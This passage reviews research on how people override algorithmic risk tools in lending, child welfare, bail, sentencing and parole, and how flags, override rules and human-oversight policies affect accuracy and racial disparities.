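The closest thing to a replication is *Beyond Procedure* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), whose team includes two of the original researchers. They used language models in place of people and compared five ways of making lists on four tasks. Benefits tended to be more equal between groups when the lists differed less in length, but less equal when they differed less in coverage. The researchers favour a separate cut-off for each cluster of answers that are similarly hard to predict, rather than for each group of people.

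Language models are a doubtful substitute for people here. On the three original tasks, they showed a wider gap with equal coverage, as people did, but the sizes were far from the human results. For recordings, the gap was 79% with language models and 28% with people, and for biographies it was 8% and 33%. Liu and colleagues present the method as a cheap first check before human trials, which seems about right.

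Other researchers question whether group averages are the right target. *Counterfactually Fair Conformal Prediction* (2025) cites the experiment as a reason to seek fairness for individuals, and adjusts the method so that a person's list depends less on their group. *Tilted Mondrian* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), again with some of the original researchers, shows that averages can hide the problem. Women's lists might be shorter on average only because more of the women work in occupations that are easy to predict, even if their lists are longer than men's within every occupation. Equalising the average length would then make things worse for women in each occupation.

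### Flagging a doubtful prediction or withholding it

Software can hide a prediction that is too uncertain and leave the decision to a person. Sargeant and colleagues compare this with showing the prediction beside a yellow warning flag, for decisions about loans and sentencing in Britain. Both approaches use the same entropy threshold to identify predictions that are too uncertain. For such a prediction about a loan applicant, the lender sees nothing under the first approach and, for example, "low risk" with a flag under the second.

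Withholding uncertain predictions assumes that people judge doubtful cases better on their own, and a confidence figure is useful only if the same is true. Withholding also discards some information. A lender who knows that the threshold is 0.9 can work out that the model's estimate of the chance of default was between 32% and 68%, but not whether it was 35% or 65%.

Withholding uncertain predictions also creates two classes of applicant, because those whose predictions are withheld have to wait for a manual review and depend on the judgement of whichever loan officer they get. People with little credit history are more likely to be in this group because their predictions are more often uncertain. Sargeant and colleagues cite technical research in which this practice increased differences in accuracy between groups.

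Flagging keeps everyone in the same process, but a flag can give the lender an excuse to refuse. Sargeant and colleagues worry most about flags on favourable predictions. Suppose the model gives an applicant from a minority group a 45% chance of default and labels her "low risk", with a flag because 45% is close to 50%. The lender, who already had doubts about applicants from that group, overrides the prediction and refuses the loan. Without the flag, she might have got it. A judge could also override a flagged "low risk" prediction for a defendant.

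Flagging uncertain predictions can produce unequal results even if lenders have no prejudice. Suppose lenders refuse 20% of applicants with a flagged favourable prediction and 2% of those with an unflagged one, whatever their group. If 10% of favourable predictions are flagged for the majority and 30% for a minority, lenders will refuse 3.8% of the majority applicants whom the model favoured and 7.4% of the minority applicants whom it favoured.

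Sargeant and colleagues conclude on legal grounds that flagging uncertain predictions is preferable to withholding them. Under Britain's Equality Act 2010, a neutral rule can be unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. They think a claimant could show that withholding causes such a disadvantage, because it sends cases through a separate and less consistent process. The lender would then have to explain why it did not recalibrate the model or use flags instead. Flagging is easier to defend because the lender still sees the prediction, but it could fail the test if flags led to biased refusals at a particular bank.

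Public bodies also have a duty to look for such problems. In 2020, the Court of Appeal held that South Wales Police had breached this duty by failing to take reasonable steps to find out whether their face recognition software was biased. The court did not require proof that it was biased. Private lenders have no equivalent duty.

British data law gives companies a reason to adopt flags whether or not they work. Under a 2025 act, certain safeguards apply only to decisions without "meaningful human involvement". If a loan officer sees a prediction and a flag, her review may count as meaningful involvement even if she always follows the prediction, and the applicant could then lose those safeguards.

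None of this shows that flags lead to better decisions, and Sargeant and colleagues say the question is open. They call for research on whether flags produce different override rates for different groups. A lender could test this by showing flags to a random half of its loan officers and comparing how often each half refuses applicants with favourable predictions. It would learn fairly quickly whether flags increase refusals more for some groups than for others. It would have to wait for repayments to learn whether the loans that officers still approved were better ones, and it would never learn whether the refused applicants would have repaid.

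## Overrides and the rules that govern them

Agencies usually allow overrides in the hope that staff will catch the tool's mistakes. Researchers can rarely check whether this happens, because they seldom know which outputs were mistaken, but a software fault in Pennsylvania made it possible.

### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child-welfare hotline began using its screening tool in August 2016. For some time afterwards, the software wrongly read some facts about families as zero, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. The county disclosed the fault. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, by Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova, then compared the scores workers had seen with recalculated scores. It left out calls that the law required the county to investigate, since workers had no choice about those.

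Most of the errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for the label "mandatory screen-in". The screen showed this label if any child scored 18 or more out of 20 for the risk of removal from home, and a worker then needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

Despite the label's name, workers investigated only 66% of the cases that carried it. They rejected the label somewhat more often when it was wrong, but they still investigated 57% of those cases.

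Workers were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the displayed score was 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. These seem to have been good choices, because social workers offered services to more than half of the investigated families whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

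The workers had two advantages. They could open the records that the software had misread, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. A worker who saw a low score beside a long family history had an obvious reason to doubt the score. A biased model would be harder to catch, because if a tool gives too much weight to a parent's old prison term, nothing in the family's file will look out of place.

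The "correct" score was also only the model's prediction from the right data, and it didn't establish whether the child was in danger. Some recalculated scores differed because the file had changed, for instance when officials identified a different suspected perpetrator. If an investigation led to such a change, the worker's decision to investigate would look more perceptive than it was. De-Arteaga and her co-authors thought these changes mattered less than the fault.

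### Racial gaps in child welfare

The county investigated about 45% of cases both before and after it introduced the tool. The rate fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have carried the mandatory label, the rate rose for both groups, slightly more for white children, and did not vary with neighbourhood poverty.

Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and others drew the stronger conclusion that workers in the same county had reduced the tool's racial disparities. County staff then pointed out problems with the data and sent a better set. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues reran all their analyses in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (2022).

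| Share of children investigated | Black | White | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Workers with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |

The last row shows what would have happened if the county had investigated every child the tool rated as high risk, and nobody else. The gap in workers' decisions was much smaller. But the county never used such a rule, and the workers' gap hardly changed when the county introduced the tool. Workers seem to have stopped the tool from widening the gap, which is useful, but they did not narrow the existing gap.

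A smaller gap also doesn't prove that the decisions were better. In the original analysis, the tool alone was right for 51.0% of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5%. With the new data, the workers did better, at 50.4% to the tool's 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that it was unclear which was more accurate. They had to judge both by the outcomes the tool predicts, which workers were not trying to predict.

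*Better Together?*, a randomized trial in Colorado, avoided this problem by using hospital records. It covers 4,681 children reported to one county's child-protection agency over 17 months from November 2020. Teams of about five workers discussed each report and decided together whether to investigate. For a random share of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20, which they were free to ignore.

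Children whose teams could see the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than children whose teams could not. Their average on an index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment was also 0.05 standard deviations lower, which was only just statistically significant. Yet the teams that saw the score did not investigate more often overall, or target children with high scores. They seem to have become better at choosing among children with similar scores. Among children with a score of 20 whom the teams did not investigate, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and only 0.1 above when they could.

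The teams' notes suggest a reason. When they had the score, the teams wrote more about who had custody and what had recently changed in the family. The tool summarized the family's past but contained nothing about the new allegation, so it may have saved the teams time on old records and left them more time for the call. The benefits were almost entirely in complicated cases, such as those where the teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

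Without the score, teams' investigation rate was about 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for other children. With the score, they investigated fewer low-scoring Black children, and the researchers detected no increase in harm. But the trial included only about 170 Black children, so the researchers could easily have missed an increase.

### Judges who did worse than the tool

Overrides of a bail tool in a large mid-Atlantic city were much less successful. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges there between 2016 and 2020. The judges jailed 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

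Comparing judges fairly is difficult because a strict judge may see few released defendants get into trouble without being any better at recognizing risk. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

effect of overriding = misconduct rate among the people the judge released − misconduct rate among an equal number of people with the lowest scores

Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them miss court or are arrested again, a misconduct rate of 20%. If only 12 of the 80 lowest-scoring defendants would have done so, the tool's rate is 15%, and the judge's choices have added 5 percentage points. A judge who follows the tool's ranking gets a difference of zero, no matter how many people they release.

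The misconduct rate under the tool can't be fully observed, because the judge jailed some of the low-scoring defendants the tool would have released. Angelova and colleagues estimated the missing part with the method that Arnold, Dobbie and Hull used in New York, which extends the trend across judges to a hypothetical judge who releases everyone. They repeated this for the defendants at or below each score to estimate the tool's misconduct rate at any release rate. Without this step, the data would have been consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of judges doing worse than the tool.

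An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the tool. On average, overriding it added 2.4 percentage points to the misconduct rate. About 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. People released at random would be a cross-section of all defendants, with a misconduct rate of about 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among those the judges actually released. The comparison with chance is much less certain than the comparison with the tool, because the margin of error on the 69% runs from roughly 41% to 97%.

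The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others, and for similar defendants, but they made better use of facts that the tool left out. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of risk, and too little to warnings from court staff, such as a warning that a defendant had threatened a witness. They also set cash bail more often, while the better judges more often ordered conditions such as drug treatment.

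Weaker judges also reacted more to alarming news. After hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for serious violence, they jailed more unrelated low-risk defendants. In a survey, they gave far more weight to demographics such as race. The better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford.

These differences seem to reflect skill more than luck, because judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second. Experience, political party and a law degree did not predict who would do well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that figure is very uncertain because it is based on only 62 judges. The better group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the tool was below 90%, so some of its members probably did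 do worse.

About a third of the judges treated white and non-white defendants of equal risk more equally than the tool would have. The more accurate judges tended to be in this group, so fairer decisions did not generally come with poor accuracy.

### A trial in which the tool did worse

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly decided whether the court would see the Public Safety Assessment in each of 1,891 cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* reports the trial's interim results. *Better Together?* notes that the trial evaluated only one judge.

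The researchers counted two kinds of mistake: setting cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, and giving a signature bond to someone who then got into trouble. They could not observe how many people on cash bail would have been fine without it. But they could still measure whether the tool changed the number of mistakes. As shares of all defendants:

mistakes = q − (signature bond, no trouble) + (signature bond, trouble)

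Here q is the share of defendants who would stay out of trouble if everyone received a signature bond. Nobody knows q, but random assignment makes it the same, on average, with and without the tool, so it cancels out when we subtract one mistake rate from the other. Suppose the tool raises the share of defendants who receive a signature bond and stay out of trouble from 60% to 62%, and lowers the share who receive one and get into trouble from 15% to 14%. The mistake rate then falls by 3 percentage points, whatever q is.

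In the trial, seeing the tool's recommendations raised the judge's agreement with them from about 70% to 76%, but it did not significantly change the rate of mistakes. The judge also did not become noticeably better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

Following the tool every time would have led to more unnecessary cash bail. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results from the mid-Atlantic city, because the two studies tested different things. Angelova and colleagues held the release rate constant, so they tested only how well the tool ranks people. The Wisconsin study tested the recommendations as local officials had written them, which called for cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in about 25%. A tool can rank defendants better than most judges do and still produce bad recommendations if officials set the wrong cutoffs. The Wisconsin judge may also have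 been unusually good.

Dyevre reads the null result and judges' frequent overrides as a sign that judges do not rely too heavily on these tools. In Virginia, a sentencing tool's influence shrank over time. The review also cites an analysis of 22 studies that found small reductions in imprisonment and reoffending after courts introduced such tools, though more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. This is all good evidence that judges do not follow the tools blindly. But judges who reject many recommendations can still accept the wrong ones, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode the tool often and badly.

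### Who benefits from overrides

Virginia gave its judges a tool meant to identify low-risk offenders whom they could keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found, as Dyevre describes, that a defendant's age, marital status and job were associated with more lenient sentences than the tool advised, while being Black was associated with longer ones. They estimated that always following the tool would have led to shorter sentences, less imprisonment and slightly more reoffending. They assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, so the estimate does not account for anything else the judges knew.

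A similar pattern appeared in Kentucky after the legislature's 2011 recommendations on money bail. An early study by Alex Albright, cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that judges overrode these recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white ones. Judges in whiter counties also followed them more often. Both differences widened the racial gap in jailing, even though the recommendations depended only on risk level.

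Parole officers in Georgia can override a tool that recommends how closely to supervise people after prison. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) looked at 8,352 people whose scores were near the line between two levels of supervision. Officers chose stricter supervision than the tool advised for 15% of them and looser supervision for 11%. The stricter overrides reduced reoffending, while the looser ones had no significant effect.

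This result is weaker evidence of good judgement than it sounds. Closer supervision might reduce reoffending for almost anyone, in which case the officers did not need to be good at choosing whom to supervise. White people made up 43% of those for whom officers followed the tool, but only 35% of those they supervised more strictly than it recommended. The figures do not show whether the extra supervision benefited Black parolees or only burdened them.

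### Recommendations and blame

Albright's explanation of the Kentucky results is that judges could share the blame for a bad release. This relies on wrongful releases being easier to see than wrongful detentions. Everyone can see the mistake when a released man attacks someone, but nobody finds out that a jailed man would have been harmless.

Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, tried to isolate the effect of a tool's recommendations from that of its predictions. The predictions had not changed, but lenient decisions rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants overall, and by about 40% among those just below the high-risk cutoff.

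The recommendation may not account for all of this, because the law also told judges to consider the risk level, which some may previously have ignored. To separate the two effects, Albright examined cases near the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Judges' decisions there suggested that they had already been using the levels in about 80% of cases. After adjusting for this, Albright estimated that the recommendation itself increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the high-risk line.

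Another check was limited to people charged with minor offences who had no risk factors. A judge learns nothing new about them from a "low risk" label, yet lenient decisions still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Better information doesn't easily explain these results, but they don't prove that judges were worried about blame. A judge might follow the recommendation out of respect for the legislature, or because accepting a default saves effort, and the court records would look the same. Researchers could separate these motives by varying how publicly a court attributes each decision to the judge or to the state's policy.

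Albright cites work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, who found that mistaken recommendations affected judges' sentences. They used arithmetic mistakes in sentencing guidelines much as De-Arteaga and her co-authors used the software fault. A study of such errors in Maryland, described in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that judges tended to accept recommendations that were mistakenly low for violent crimes and to discount those that were mistakenly high.

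### Rules on overriding

Agencies can try to improve overrides by changing the procedure. None of these studies randomly assigned an override rule, so the evidence is mostly indirect.

| Rule | Closest evidence |
|---|---|
| A supervisor must approve | Allegheny County used it, but introduced it together with the score |
| The decider must give written reasons | Interviews with pretrial officers in Virginia |
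| A second person must review the case | Comparisons of larger and smaller teams in Colorado |
| The decider must record a judgement before seeing the output | No field test in these studies |
| The agency limits overrides | Simulations using the Colorado and mid-Atlantic data |
| The agency audits overrides by group | Researchers' own analyses, with no test of a required audit |

Requiring supervisor approval or written reasons for overrides makes it harder to disagree with the tool, but no harder to agree with it. Suppose staff follow 90% of a tool's correct recommendations and 70% of its wrong ones, and a new rule halves overrides of both kinds. Staff now follow 95% of the correct recommendations and 85% of the wrong ones. If the tool is right about 80% of people in the majority, the share of correct decisions for the majority rises from 78% to 79%. If it is right about only 60% of people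 in a minority, the share for the minority falls from 66% to 63%. When the majority is large enough, the overall average still rises, so an agency that looked only at that average could easily think the rule had worked.

In Allegheny County, the share of cases investigated among those that qualified for the mandatory label rose from 58% to 71% after the county adopted the tool. The score, the label and the need for a supervisor's approval may each have contributed. In the mid-Atlantic city, officers who prepare reports for judges also needed a supervisor's approval to recommend departing from the tool. They recommended departing in about 8% of cases, and nearly all of those recommendations were harsher than the tool's. This may be because supervisors dislike the risk of a lenient mistake, or because officers rarely ask for leniency.

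Requiring staff to justify overrides in writing gives an agency a record to check, but staff can avoid the requirement by changing what they enter into the tool. For *Overriding (In)justice*, Riley (2024) interviewed 74 people who work with pretrial tools, 48 of them in Virginia. Officers there must justify a formal override to the court in writing. Many also described adjusting the inputs or outputs informally. For example, one input to Virginia's tool is whether the defendant is employed, and one officer counted undeclared work because he or she thought the point was whether a job filled the person's time. That may well be sensible, but a judge who reads the score has no way of knowing about it. A stricter rule on formal overrides might lead to more of these hidden adjustments.

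A second reviewer could catch a mistake the first missed. In the Colorado trial, teams had to agree unanimously, and on some measures the tool reduced disparities more when larger teams used it, but the county did not assign team sizes at random. A reviewer who sees the same score and the first person's decision may simply follow them, as people did when they compared faces that already had a label. Having the reviewer decide before seeing either would probably help, though it would take more time.

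If decision-makers recorded their own judgement before seeing the output, an agency could measure how much they rely on the tool, as laboratory experiments do. But people may defend a judgement once they have written it down, even when the tool is right. The Colorado teams took a milder approach and read the whole allegation aloud before anyone looked up the score.

There is a case for limiting overrides by the mid-Atlantic judges, since following the tool at their existing release rates would have reduced misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. But a general ban would also stop the better judges from improving on the tool. Letting only those judges override would avoid this problem, but they are hard to identify because the estimates of each judge's performance were usually too imprecise, even with roughly 600 cases per judge.

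In Colorado, limiting overrides would probably have helped little. Once teams had the score, the high-scoring children they chose not to investigate suffered only slightly more harm than average. In a simulation, investigating only the highest-scoring 30% of children would have meant investigating Hispanic and low-income children more often than the teams did, without reducing harm to them any more. State law also rules out such a policy, because some allegations require an investigation and others don't justify one, regardless of the family's history.

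An agency auditing judges' decisions by group can count how often they override "release" recommendations for Black and white defendants, but it can see how a decision turned out only when the judge released the defendant. An audit based on visible failures would therefore identify mistakes in lenient overrides but hardly ever in harsh ones, and judges who knew this would have another reason to be harsh. In the mid-Atlantic city, people jailed against the tool's advice were more often non-white and homeless, so much of the harm would fall on them. Large courts that assign cases to judges at random can estimate the missing outcomes for judges as a group, as Angelova and colleagues did.

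### Does human oversight excuse bad tools?

Ben Green, who ran the experiments on risk scores with Yiling Chen, thinks rules like these can do harm. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) argues that most research shows people cannot reliably correct an algorithm's errors and biases. Policies that rely on people to do so give a false sense of security, which makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed tools. They also reduce the pressure on the companies and officials responsible for a tool, because the person overseeing it was supposed to catch its mistakes.

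The evidence from the mid-Atlantic city supports the claim about people's abilities, but the child-welfare studies are serious evidence against it. Workers in Allegheny County partly corrected wrong scores, and the Colorado teams got better results for children without following the score closely. De-Arteaga and her co-authors add that technical faults are always possible, and that a fully automated system would have turned every wrong score into a decision.

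That last point is a good argument against removing people, and it is compatible with Green's criticism of using their presence to justify a tool. People in the two child-welfare studies had information that the tool lacked, and the Colorado researchers tested whether access to the tool helped. An agency with neither such information nor such a test can't assume those results apply to it. It would need to show that its own staff catch errors before offering their oversight as a reason to trust the tool.

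The argument about responsibility is harder to answer, because it can hold even where oversight works. Workers who quietly correct a faulty score protect the family involved, but they may also delay the discovery of the fault. And if Albright is right about blame, a judge can avoid responsibility by pointing to the recommendation, while its designers can avoid it by pointing out that the judge was free to ignore it.
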